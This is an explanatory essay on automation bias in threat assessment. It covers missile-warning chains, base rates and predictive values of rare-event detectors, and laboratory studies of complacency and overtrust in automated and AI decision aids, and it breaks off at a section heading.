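# Automation bias in threat assessment: why operators overtrust warning systems that seldom err visibly

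## Threat-warning systems, their operators and the meaning of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies, usually by accepting its output instead of seeking and weighing other information. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write that people with this bias watch both the machine and the task less closely, give the machine more responsibility than it was designed to handle, and in severe cases follow its recommendation despite contradictory evidence.

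Automation bias matters a good deal in threat assessment, the work of judging whether an attack is under way. People who do this work depend on *detectors*, here meaning any system that reports whether a threat is present, from a radar network to an AI model. Real attacks are rare, operators have little time to judge a report, and people can die if an operator misses a real attack or believes a false alarm.

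### From sensor to commander

The American system for warning of nuclear missiles has the fullest public record. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how it currently detects and tracks them. If an intercontinental ballistic missile left its silo in Russia, infrared satellites would detect the heat of its motor during the boost phase, the first minutes of powered flight, and ground radars would track the missile later, in mid-course.

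At this stage the system has detected only a patch of heat, which it compares with the infrared signatures of earlier launches. In their investigation, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signatures. The system has to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its crews with irrelevant detections, and the senators called that balance a continuing problem.

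An instruction that US Strategic Command issued in 2011, and may since have replaced, divides missile warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out from the missile's location and heading whether it threatens the United States or its interests. Notification means passing the result to the command centres. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) quotes the instruction's statement that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated", though engineers can adjust it.

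Satellite-warning crews handle the report next. One such crew reports launches and nuclear detonations for people ranging from combatant commanders to the president (U.S. Space Force, *2nd Space Warning Squadron*, 2024). The crew works from infrared data and cannot look at the launch site. Its report goes to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that judges whether North America is under attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the Cold War procedure. NORAD's command director immediately contacted sensor sites around the world, while the Pentagon's command centre opened a conference call between the command posts. The director then told everyone on the call whether the launch was a threat.

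The other people on that call could check only some of the warning data for themselves. In 1980 there were four main command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's alternate site, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater found that the satellites and PAVE PAWS, a radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for the US Congress, adds that NORAD sent its warning messages with an assessment of its own confidence.

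This arrangement limited the system's main safeguard, which officials call dual phenomenology. Two kinds of sensor that depend on different physics should both detect a real missile, one from the heat of its motor and the other from radar reflections. For submarine-launched missiles, a duty officer at SAC could compare NORAD's report with direct data from both kinds of sensor, but for intercontinental missiles he received the radar data only after NORAD had processed it. Until the summer of 1980, NORAD's own crew had no display of what their equipment was sending to the other posts.

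An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take less. Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, has published a minute-by-minute timeline in which the warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence at four minutes. If confidence is medium or high, aides notify the president between the fourth and ninth minutes, and the head of Strategic Command then briefs him in about a minute. In Hart and Goldwater's sequence, the radars pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites do, so the first confidence report probably rests only on the heat that the satellites detect. The president has the most authority, but he is told last, in a few sentences from a general, and has the least information to check the warning against.

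Hart and Goldwater stressed that trained people judge the data at every step and that only they can order action. The chain is therefore a *decision support system*, in which software gives a person an assessment or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them.

### The four outcomes of a report

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The invented counts below describe a coastal radar station whose software examines 10,000 tracks in a year, ten of them hostile.

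| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| No threat present | 100 | 9,890 | 9,990 |
| Total | 108 | 9,892 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is how often a threat is present when the detector makes an assessment, here 10 times in 10,000, or 0.1%. *Sensitivity* is the share of real threats that the detector reports, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The remaining 20% is its miss rate. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of threat-free occasions on which the detector reports a threat, here 100 of 9,990, or about 1%.

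An officer on watch knows whether the alarm has sounded, but not which row of the table she is in. She therefore needs the *predictive value* of the detector's report, the probability that it is true. The positive predictive value, for an alarm, is 8 of 108, or about 7%. The negative predictive value, for a "no attack" report, is 9,890 of 9,892, or 99.98%. The same detector thus misses a fifth of all attacks, raises alarms that are usually false, and is almost never wrong when it is silent.

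Predictive values depend on the base rate as well as on the detector. In a wartime strait where 1,000 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, the same radar with the same settings catches 800 of the hostile tracks and raises about 90 false alarms. Roughly nine alarms in ten are therefore true, while about one "no attack" report in 46 is wrong.

Operators can also change a warning system's settings. A lower alarm threshold catches more real threats but causes more false alarms. Theatre commanders face missiles with short flight times, so they have made a similar trade-off. Under what the 2011 instruction calls "assured" warning, Hayes explains, they want the fastest possible report and accept that more reports will be false. Strategic warning, on which a decision about nuclear weapons may depend, must meet a stricter standard of accuracy.

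Real records seldom fill the whole table. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences that American command posts held in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and another 1,544 routine ones. As of their October 1980 report, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which brings in the president. The 1979 counts give some information about false alarms, but the row for real attacks is empty, so they cannot be used to estimate sensitivity, which is calculated from that row alone.

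### Errors of omission and of commission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistakes. One is the *omission error*, a failure to act on a threat because the system gave no alert. In a hypothetical case, a frigate's software classifies a small drone flying low over the water as a bird and raises no alarm. The radar picture on the next screen shows the track closing on the ship in a straight line at a steady speed. The watch officer doesn't study the picture because she has heard no alarm, and the drone strikes the ship.

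A *commission error* means acting on a system's wrong report despite contrary evidence. In another invented example, an air-defence battery's display labels an approaching aircraft as a hostile missile. The aircraft is flying at a constant height along a civil air route, and a neighbouring unit has just identified it by radio as a transport. The battery commander knows all this but fires because the display shows a missile. Kahn and colleagues use the US Army's Patriot system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, as their example of commission error.

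Both invented officers could have checked other evidence. If the drone had looked like a bird on every screen, the loss of the ship would count against the detector and perhaps against whoever bought it, but it would be hard to call the officer biased. So it matters what each person in the warning chain can see independently. Someone who receives only processed conclusions has little chance to commit automation bias or to catch a mistake.

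### Neighbouring terms

Writers often use *overtrust*, *complacency* and *automation bias* interchangeably, though they mean different things. *Overtrust* is having a higher opinion of a system than its tested performance on the case at hand justifies. *Complacency* is checking the system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* is letting the system's output replace other information when making a judgement.

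Overtrust and infrequent checking often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An operator may overtrust a radar and still check it every ten minutes because a checklist tells him to. Another may think the radar mediocre but hardly ever check it because she has four other screens to watch, so a campaign to lower operators' trust would do little to make her check it more often.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite of automation bias: rejecting a system's correct advice in favour of one's own or another person's judgement. It can do as much damage, and Kahn and colleagues include a naval case in which bias against the automation caused the harm. Because the definition covers only correct advice, it excludes the Soviet duty officer who disbelieved a false satellite report of American missiles in 1983.

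Two other terms describe how operators respond to a warning system, whether or not the response is a mistake. *Reliance* means taking no precaution while the system is silent, and *compliance* means acting as the system directs when it sounds an alarm.

### How much dependence is too much

Relying on a good warning system is sensible. People build detectors to do what people do badly or cannot do at all, and an operator who second-guessed every report would lose that benefit. Judging whether an operator showed automation bias therefore requires a standard for how far that operator should have followed the system, given the information and time available.

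The coastal radar shows how one might set the threshold for acting on an alarm. It gives 100 false alarms for every 8 true ones, so each alarm has about a 7% chance of being true. If the officer has nothing else to go on, acting on an alarm makes sense only when ignoring a true one would do more than 12.5 times as much harm as responding to a false one (100 divided by 8). The same alarm can therefore justify sending a crew to its stations, which easily meets this condition, but probably not firing at an aircraft that may be full of passengers.

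Until June 1980, SAC's standing orders required its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker crews on the ground upon any indication of a missile attack. After that, under most conditions, he first had to compare the data coming directly from the sensors with what NORAD was sending. An officer who privately doubted a report but sent crews to their aircraft under the old rule was obeying an order. The order was defensible because starting engines takes little effort and can be reversed, while bombers still on the ground when missiles land are lost.

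The same reasoning applies when the system reports no attack. The coastal radar misses a threat in about one of every 4,900 "no attack" reports. Whether an officer should check the raw picture each time depends on how much time and attention a check takes, how likely she is to spot what the software missed, and how bad a missed attack would be. On a fishing-protection patrol, she may well not need to check every time. Calling her complacent for not checking is only a guess unless those quantities have been worked through.

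A single disaster is weak evidence of automation bias. A person who always follows a detector that is right 99 times in 100 will be wrong about once in 100 times, and in hindsight the trust will look foolish. Accident investigators know the outcome and can seldom establish how accurate the detector had been in tests under the same conditions. Experimenters, by contrast, can decide when the detector will be wrong, control what else participants see, and give the same task to a second group without the detector. If the group with the detector misses things that the other group catches, that is strong evidence of bias.

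### Where the idea came from

Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* before it had a name, writing about industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. Much of his remaining job is monitoring the automatic system to check that it works properly, although the firm installed it because it does the job better than he can.

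Bainbridge pointed out that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The usual remedy is an automatic alarm, but she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working properly. The operator is unlikely to, because operators will not monitor equipment well if it has run acceptably for a long time. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and she suspected that the most successful ones, which rarely need human intervention, might require the greatest investment in operator training.

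In the 1990s the American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias and studied it in the laboratory. They observed how people used automated aids in simulated flight and classified the resulting mistakes as errors of omission or commission. Research on complacency developed in parallel, with its own tasks and measures. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought the two lines of research together, arguing that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention.

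The operator Bainbridge describes works in a plant where things occasionally go wrong. The crew of a missile-warning centre, by contrast, may serve for years without a real attack, and the detector's "no attack" report is correct on every quiet day. Users can learn to trust such a system too much, even though it is almost always right.

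## Why years of correct "no attack" reports say little about a detector

People usually judge an instrument by how often it has been right. This works for a kitchen thermometer, which its owner can check in ice water and in boiling water, but it works badly for a detector of something that hardly ever happens. Nearly all of the detector's correct reports come from days when there was nothing to detect, and a device that always reported "no attack" would have been right on those days too.

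A hypothetical detector makes one report a day. The chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about one attack every 274 years. The detector catches half of all attacks (a sensitivity of 50%) and raises a false alarm on one threat-free day in 1,000. Its low sensitivity is a serious defect, but its users could work with it for decades without finding out.

### Accuracy when attacks are rare

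Overall accuracy is the share of all reports that are correct. Write p for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-alarm rate. A report can be correct because an attack came and the detector caught it, which has probability p × s. It can also be correct because no attack came and the detector stayed silent, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − f). Adding the two gives:

accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

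For this detector, the first term is 0.000005 and the second is about 0.99899, so accuracy is about 99.9%. Catching attacks is the detector's purpose, but it contributes only five parts in a million to the score.

The painted box has a sensitivity of zero and no false alarms, so its accuracy is 1 − p, or 99.999%, which is higher than the real detector's. Raising the real detector's sensitivity from 50% to 99% would increase its accuracy by about 0.0005 percentage points, while halving its false-alarm rate would add 0.05 points, a hundred times as much. A defence ministry that rewarded contractors for overall accuracy would therefore be paying them to make the detector raise fewer alarms, and the easiest way to do that is to let it miss more attacks.

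*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017), written for managers of American defence and homeland-security programmes, gives a less extreme example. A hypothetical scanner examines 10,100 items of air cargo, 100 of which contain a threat such as a bomb. It catches 90 of the threats and raises 500 false alarms, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A scanner that cleared every item would be 99% accurate and miss all 100 threats. Cazares uses more informative measures than accuracy. She explains that developers look at sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, while operators care about the two predictive values, which are how often an alarm is correct and how often an all-clear is correct. The scanner does well on the developers' measures, but 85% of its alarms are false.

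Accuracy also depends on what one counts as an occasion. If a scanner examines parcels one by one, one can count the harmless parcels it rightly passed. A radar that watches the sky continuously has no separate occasions to count, and Cazares cautions that for such systems nobody can properly calculate the false-alarm rate as a share of threat-free occasions. Engineers often count false alarms per hour or per kilometre instead. Suppose the imaginary detector reported every minute rather than every day, with the same sensor and the same ten or so false alarms in 10,000 days. It would make 14.4 million reports, and its accuracy would rise above 99.9999% although it was no better at catching attacks.

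This problem has affected the assessment of a real detector, the Conflict Probe, which warns American air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close together. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) first pooled 12 experiments and estimated that an imperfect aid has to be at least 65% correct to help its user, with a margin of uncertainty from 39% to 72%. The software scored above that range when they credited it with a large number of aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below it when they gave no credit for ignored pairs.

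Rein and colleagues concluded that a correct response should raise the software's score only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information. If two aircraft are at opposite ends of a sector and flying apart, the controller learns nothing when the software reports that they won't collide. Most "no attack" reports in peacetime are similarly uninformative.

### What 10,000 quiet days can teach

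In 10,000 days, a little over 27 years, the imaginary detector should produce about ten false alarms and face 0.1 attacks on average. The chance that no attack comes in that time is about 90%. Suppose none does, the detector raises exactly ten false alarms, and an analyst who began with no idea of either error rate now wants to estimate both.

A Bayesian estimate starts with a spread of possible values and gives more weight to those that make the observed record more likely. If the false-alarm rate is f, the probability of the record is proportional to:

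f¹⁰ × (1 − f)⁹⁹⁹⁰

This expression is largest when f is 1 in 1,000 and falls quickly on either side. An analyst who began by treating every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would end up 95% sure that the rate is between about 0.55 and 1.8 per 1,000.

Sensitivity does not appear in the expression, because there have been no days with an attack. A detector that catches 1% of attacks and one that catches 99% would be equally likely to produce this record, so the record gives her no reason to favour either. If her average estimate of sensitivity was 50% at the start, it is still 50% after 27 years, and another 27 quiet years would not change it.

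A single attack would raise her average estimate of the detector's sensitivity to 67% if the detector caught it, or lower it to 33% if the detector missed it. But to reject, at the usual 5% level, the possibility that sensitivity is below 90%, she would have to see the detector catch 29 attacks in a row. At one attack per 100,000 days, she would wait nearly 8,000 years on average for the 29th.

Evidence about sensitivity therefore has to come from outside the daily record, such as from simulated attacks or events that resemble an attack. Missile-warning satellites observe real launches of test missiles and space rockets, which is good evidence that they can detect a burning rocket motor. It is weaker evidence that they would detect a massed attack planned to evade them.

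Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, lists conditions that make it less risky to use AI in a nuclear arsenal. One is that people can readily identify the system's successes and failures by comparing its output with a clear ground truth. An attack detector has a clear ground truth, because everyone knows the next morning whether missiles landed. But if the ground truth is always "no attack", it can expose only false alarms, not missed attacks. To establish how well the detector works, its users need known cases of both attack and no attack.

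The rule that quiet days provide no evidence about sensitivity assumes that the analyst's beliefs about the two error rates are independent, and sometimes they should not be. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the detector is dead and can never raise an alarm, perhaps because a contractor never connected a cable. A working detector would give a false alarm about once every 1,000 days. If 1,000 days pass without any alarm, the chance that the detector is dead rises from 10% to about 23%. After 10,000 such days, it is close to certain. A single false alarm would rule out a dead detector. Unbroken silence can therefore be evidence that the detector is dead, even though a crew may well find it reassuring.

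Alarm thresholds create a similar connection. Suppose the detector sounds when a sensor reading passes some threshold, readings on quiet days follow a bell curve, and an attack shifts the whole curve upwards. The detector's error rates fit a shift of 3.09 standard deviations, a measure of the curve's spread. If an engineer raises the threshold until false alarms come only once in 10,000 days, sensitivity drops from 50% to 26%. In 27 years, the crew would hear one false alarm instead of ten and would probably think the detector had improved.

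People would notice a nuclear attack even if the detector missed it, but many other threats go unnoticed when missed, so a miss can be recorded as a success. In Cazares's cargo example, staff open every item that sets off the alarm and load the rest unexamined. They find 90 bombs, all detected by the scanner, which missed ten others. If those ten never go off, because they are faulty or the smugglers only wanted to move them, the staff will have no record of a miss and may put the scanner's sensitivity at 100% when it is really 90%.

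### What a single report is worth

Predictive values divide the correct reports of one type by all the reports of that type. For an alarm, the correct ones have probability p × s and the false ones (1 − p) × f. For silence, the correct reports have probability (1 − p) × (1 − f) and the misses p × (1 − s). The two formulas are:

positive predictive value = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

negative predictive value = (1 − p) × (1 − f) / [(1 − p) × (1 − f) + p × (1 − s)]

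Before the detector reports, the chance of an attack that day is 10 in a million. If it stays silent, the chance falls to 5 in a million, so the negative predictive value is 99.9995%. An alarm raises the chance roughly 500-fold, to about 0.5%, even though about 200 alarms are false for every true one.

The painted box has a negative predictive value of 99.999%. An officer who is 99.9995% sure that no attack is under way would be almost as sure without a detector, because attacks are so rare.

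Odds make it easier to separate the detector's performance from the base rate. The odds of an attack are the chance that one is under way divided by the chance that it is not. Each report multiplies these odds by a fixed number, which is how often the detector gives that report during an attack divided by how often it gives it when there is none. For silence, the multiplier is (1 − s) / (1 − f), which is almost exactly one half. For an alarm, it is s / f, or 500. The base rate affects only the officer's starting odds.

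### The same detector in a crisis

Now suppose two nuclear powers are close to war, and an officer has good reason to put the chance of an attack at 10% before she looks at the detector (her prior). The detector has not changed, so silence still halves the odds and an alarm still multiplies them by 500. The table also shows results for a much better detector, with 99% sensitivity and the same false-alarm rate.

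| | Chance of attack before the report | After silence | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, sensitivity 50% | 10 in a million | 5 in a million | 0.5% |
| Peacetime, sensitivity 99% | 10 in a million | 0.1 in a million | 1% |
| Crisis, sensitivity 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 98% |
| Crisis, sensitivity 99% | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |

An officer whose detector has raised no alarm for years is right to believe a peacetime report of "no attack". But its reports have been correct because attacks are rare, so she would be wrong to conclude that it is good at telling an attack from a quiet day. This mistake does no harm on an ordinary day with no alarm, because an attack is very unlikely however good or bad the detector is.

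The mistake does harm when an alarm sounds in peacetime. The operator may reason that a detector which is right 99.9% of the time must be right now, although the alarm has only a 0.5% chance of being true. The mistake also does harm when the detector is silent in a crisis. If she thinks its sensitivity is 99%, she will put the chance of an attack at 0.1%, when it is really 5.3%, nearly fifty times as high. When an alarm sounds in a crisis, overestimating the detector's sensitivity again makes little difference, because an attack is then very likely with either detector.

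All this assumes that the detector makes errors at the same rates in a crisis as in peacetime, which may not be true. Armies move, aircraft disperse, and an enemy may jam sensors or choose a form of attack that they cannot detect. Suppose the false-alarm rate rises tenfold, to 1 in 100, and sensitivity falls to 30%. The chance of attack after an alarm is then 77% instead of 98%, and the chance after silence is 7.3%. These changes in error rates are guesses, and the detector could also perform better in a real crisis if commanders switched on extra sensors. We cannot tell from peacetime data which will happen.

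Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that decision support systems may fail in a crisis, just when leaders need them. No real-world data exist on which signs reliably come before a pre-emptive nuclear attack, so analysts who write rules for a warning program may not know what those signs are, and a machine-learning system has no examples to learn from. Some of the signs are also ambiguous, because a state preparing to strike first can look much like one that expects to be attacked and is preparing to retaliate.

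Chinese officials reportedly worry more about missing an attack, while American officials worry first about false alarms. A long record without attacks can give the Americans some relevant evidence because it shows how often a detector raises false alarms, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the detector would miss a real attack.

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* describes a public debate on AI in nuclear command in which Scharre said that an AI warning system might predict accurately in peacetime and then go badly wrong when a crisis produced conditions outside its training data. By then, its record could have lulled people into trusting the computer instead of thinking for themselves. His opponent, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro, had argued that faster data processing would give leaders more time to decide during a missile's short flight. She may well be right about the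 speed, but the extra time helps only if the processed data are sound, and a peacetime record cannot establish that they would be in a crisis.

Repeated reports can also mislead a crew in a crisis, because the cause of a miss often persists. If a missile is flying too low for the radar to detect, the radar will probably miss it again on the next report. Ten "no attack" reports would cut the chance of an attack from 10% to about 0.01% if their errors were independent, but when the errors share a cause, ten reports may provide little more evidence than one. A second sensor that relies on different physics helps because it is less likely to fail for the same reason.

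### Whether people make the mistake

Psychologists have studied a related error, base-rate neglect: judging how likely something is from the evidence at hand while ignoring how common it is in general. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys demonstrated it in a well-known 1978 paper, *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*. They described a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a false-alarm rate of 5%, then asked 60 doctors and medical students how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease. Assuming the test detects every case, the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and the most common answer was 95%.

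An officer who made the same error with the imaginary detector would greatly overrate its alarms. If she assumed that attack and no attack were equally likely, she would be 99.8% confident that a peacetime alarm meant an attack. But this form of base-rate neglect would not make her trust silence too much. Starting from the same even chances, and knowing that the detector missed half of all attacks, she would put the chance of an attack at 33% even when the detector was silent.

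Overtrust based on a quiet record involves a different error. The officer may know that attacks are rare and still forget it when she asks why the detector has been right so often. She takes the probability that there is no attack when the detector is silent, which is very high, as a measure of the probability that the detector will sound when there is an attack. Studies of base-rate neglect make this confusion plausible, but someone who misjudges a positive test may not misjudge a long run of negative ones.

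People partly account for base rates. In laboratory detection tasks they report a target more readily when targets are more common, though they adjust less than they should. They can also learn how reliable an alarm is. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) had people perform a tracking task while responding to warnings, with bonuses and penalties based on how well they did both. The experimenters varied the warnings' positive predictive value, the proportion of warnings that were correct. Participants responded quickly when this value was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate values, their responses split into a fast group and a slow one. Given how the experiment rewarded speed and accuracy, these strategies were close to the best available.

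*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* reports an experiment in which participants adjusted only partly to how informative the warnings were and kept responding to uninformative ones until the end. Participants found uninformative warnings hardest to ignore when the display combined the warning with the information they had to judge.

Participants in both experiments received repeated warnings. The crew of the imaginary detector hears one alarm every 1,000 days, so even if they could learn from alarms as well as the participants Getty and colleagues tested, few would serve long enough to do so. They would also learn nothing about misses from a false alarm, unless they had suspected that the detector was dead.

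Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, review several experiments on how people estimate an aid's reliability and note that people often think an imperfect aid is less reliable than it is. These results seem at first to contradict the idea that operators overtrust quiet systems. In one experiment, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told participants in a simulated warehouse that their aid was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable, when it was 75% reliable for everyone. The groups told 60% or 75% underestimated its reliability, and the group told 90% came closest to the true figure.

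One explanation for such low estimates is that people expect machines to be perfect, so each error they notice counts heavily against the machine. An aid that is 75% reliable errs in one case out of four, so its users have many errors to notice. In their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues had 36 students sort shapes with the help of an aid that was right 82% or 50% of the time. The students received feedback after every trial, so they could see the aid's errors. If visible errors lower people's estimates, people may overrate a detector that has made almost none. This is a reasonable inference from the experiments, though they did not test it.

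*AI-nuclear integration*, a student's thesis by Tao, comes closest among the studies here to testing whether a system's good record leads people to trust it in a crisis. Tao gave 113 people five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis they saw 25 warning indicators and had under two minutes to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that Tao had written but presented as an AI's. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the assessment put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

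Among participants whose AI had been reliable in all four earlier crises, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those whose AI had made one obvious error earlier. With 113 participants in total, these percentages probably represent 11, 3 and 4 launches, so a few different decisions would have changed them considerably.

Four correct assessments are some evidence that an adviser is competent, so a little extra trust was reasonable. But the AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, and those supported the opposite conclusion. No group received human advice, so Tao acknowledges that people might have deferred just as much to a human adviser. More importantly for warning systems, participants had watched the AI assess four crises and had learned the outcome of each, but they had not watched it report "no attack" on thousands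 of uneventful days. The final error was also a false alarm, so the experiment cannot show whether a good record makes people trust a system that gives no warning during a crisis.

The claim that years of correct "no attack" reports lead people to overrate a detector's sensitivity is therefore argued more than tested. Experimenters could easily test it directly by giving two groups the same detector, showing one group frequent attacks and the other none, and then asking both how many attacks out of 100 it would catch. Participants who had seen no attacks ought to answer that they don't know. If they instead gave a high figure with confidence, and then stood down in a simulated crisis because the detector was silent, they would have made the mistake the claim describes.

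A better estimate of an aid's reliability might not change what operators do. In another experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, Merritt and colleagues followed people as an aid's reliability changed. The researchers found no evidence that people who adjusted their estimates and trust to match were better at noticing when the aid failed.

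## How reliable automation leads people to stop checking

Operators can often check a detector's report. A radar officer can study the raw picture behind the software's label, and some duty officers can compare one sensor with another. Each check takes time, and when the detector is good, nearly every check confirms the report. People therefore tend to check less as they gain experience with it. Psychologists have studied this decline in laboratories since the early 1990s, but they disagree about its cause, and some doubt that checking less is a mistake.

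### How trust and checking affect each other

The usual explanation is a feedback loop. As a system produces correct outputs, its operator trusts it more and checks the raw data less often. She then notices fewer of the system's errors. Because the errors she misses cannot lower her trust, it stays high and she has no reason to start checking again.

Suppose an aid misclassifies one radar track in 100, and an operator handles 1,000 tracks a month. In her first month she checks every track and finds about ten errors. By her sixth month she checks one track in ten and finds about one error, although the aid still makes about ten.

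The loop makes her trust grow only if she counts every unchecked track as a success. That mistake is easy to make because an unnoticed error looks just like a correct output, and it makes the error rate seem to have fallen to one in 1,000. If she instead compares the errors with the tracks she checked, she still finds one error per 100, and checking less only makes her learn more slowly.

Operators can come to overtrust an aid by luck, even if they count its errors correctly. Suppose an aid is wrong once in 20 outputs on average, and 100 operators each check their first 20. About 36 will see no errors. If those 36 then stop checking, they won't find out that they trust the aid too much. The other 64, having seen errors, keep checking and end up with a fairly accurate view. Unjustified confidence therefore lasts longer than unjustified doubt. The reverse can happen when doubtful operators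 are free to switch the aid off, because they then stop learning about it too.

Researchers have tested some parts of the loop better than others. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, describe reliability as the strongest influence on trust. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, studied the link between checking and errors by comparing people prescribing drugs with and without software that warned of unsafe prescriptions. People using the software spent a smaller share of their time looking at drug references, and those who looked less made more errors of omission and commission. Fewer people opened the relevant reference when the software was wrong than when they had no software.

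The last link, from unnoticed errors back to trust, has less direct support. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy operators may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it. But its participants had only one task, classifying vessels, so the experiment did not test this.

### Constant reliability and the first failure

In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh published the experiment that established complacency as a subject of laboratory study. In four half-hour sessions, 24 people without pilot training used a simple flight simulation. They steered a cursor and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed.

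For half of the participants, the automated routine's reliability stayed constant, with the routine catching 87.5% of malfunctions for some and about 56% for the rest. For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose routine varied caught about 82% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with about 33% for those whose routine stayed constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Average reliability was the same for both halves, so the difference in detection came from how consistent the reliability was.

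A missile-warning system in peacetime is more like the constant routine, because its crew sees it behave much the same way every day. Even the better constant routine missed one malfunction in eight, so participants had far more chances to notice failures than a warning crew has.

Later experimenters made failures rarer. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Among people who also had other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than when it came in the first ten. In 2007 Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo tested highly reliable systems and found that people monitored them less well as reliability rose. People who trusted the automation more also tended to monitor it less well.

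Researchers pay special attention to the first failure after a run of correct outputs, because the operator has not yet had any reason to doubt the system. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2015) gave people correct advice on a series of faults in a simulated industrial process, then either gave wrong advice or withdrew the advice. Wrong advice did more damage than no advice, which at least let people know that they had to work out the fault themselves.

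*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Because every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the readers' deference.

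People may change their behaviour sharply once they notice a failure. Romeo and Conti report that the first failure can do particular damage to trust. Averaging results over many failures therefore mixes the first one, which people are least prepared for, with later ones they are watching for. An early-warning crew may face only one real attack, so the result for the first failure is more relevant to them than the average.

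Romeo and Conti conclude from Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, that a more accurate aid can paradoxically increase automation bias, because users trust it more and examine its output less critically. The review screened 890 papers and included 40, six of them in health care. Lyell and Coiera caution that the studies reported bias in very different ways, and that few gave the statistical significance of the bias against a control group.

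Even if the paradox holds, a more accurate aid can still be safer. Suppose one aid is wrong in 10% of cases and its users catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of cases end in an uncaught error. If a better aid is wrong in 1% of cases, at most 1% can end in an uncaught error, even if its users never check. The better aid would leave more uncaught errors only if users had caught more than 90% of the old aid's errors.

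### Failing to look, and looking without taking in

An operator can miss an error because she never looks at the evidence or because she looks without taking it in. Eye-tracking studies have found the first kind of failure. In one, described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), operators who missed automation errors had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed the automated process.

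According to Merritt and colleagues, two research teams moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, where people were already looking, but failed to eliminate complacency. Similarly, in Dietrich Manzey and colleagues' simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system, some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis from their aid even though they had opened all the readings they needed to reject it.

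One possible explanation, proposed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, is that operators who feel a system does not need their effort may let their minds wander while they watch it. If so, a supervisor who counted how often a crew opened the raw data would overestimate how much the crew had checked.

In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) draw a related distinction between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting evidence against it that was within reach; in the strong form, she attends to that evidence and follows the system anyway. The two can be hard to tell apart. In the life-support experiment, a participant who opened a reading may have understood it but trusted the aid more, or may have looked at the number without registering what it meant.

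### What workload and time pressure add

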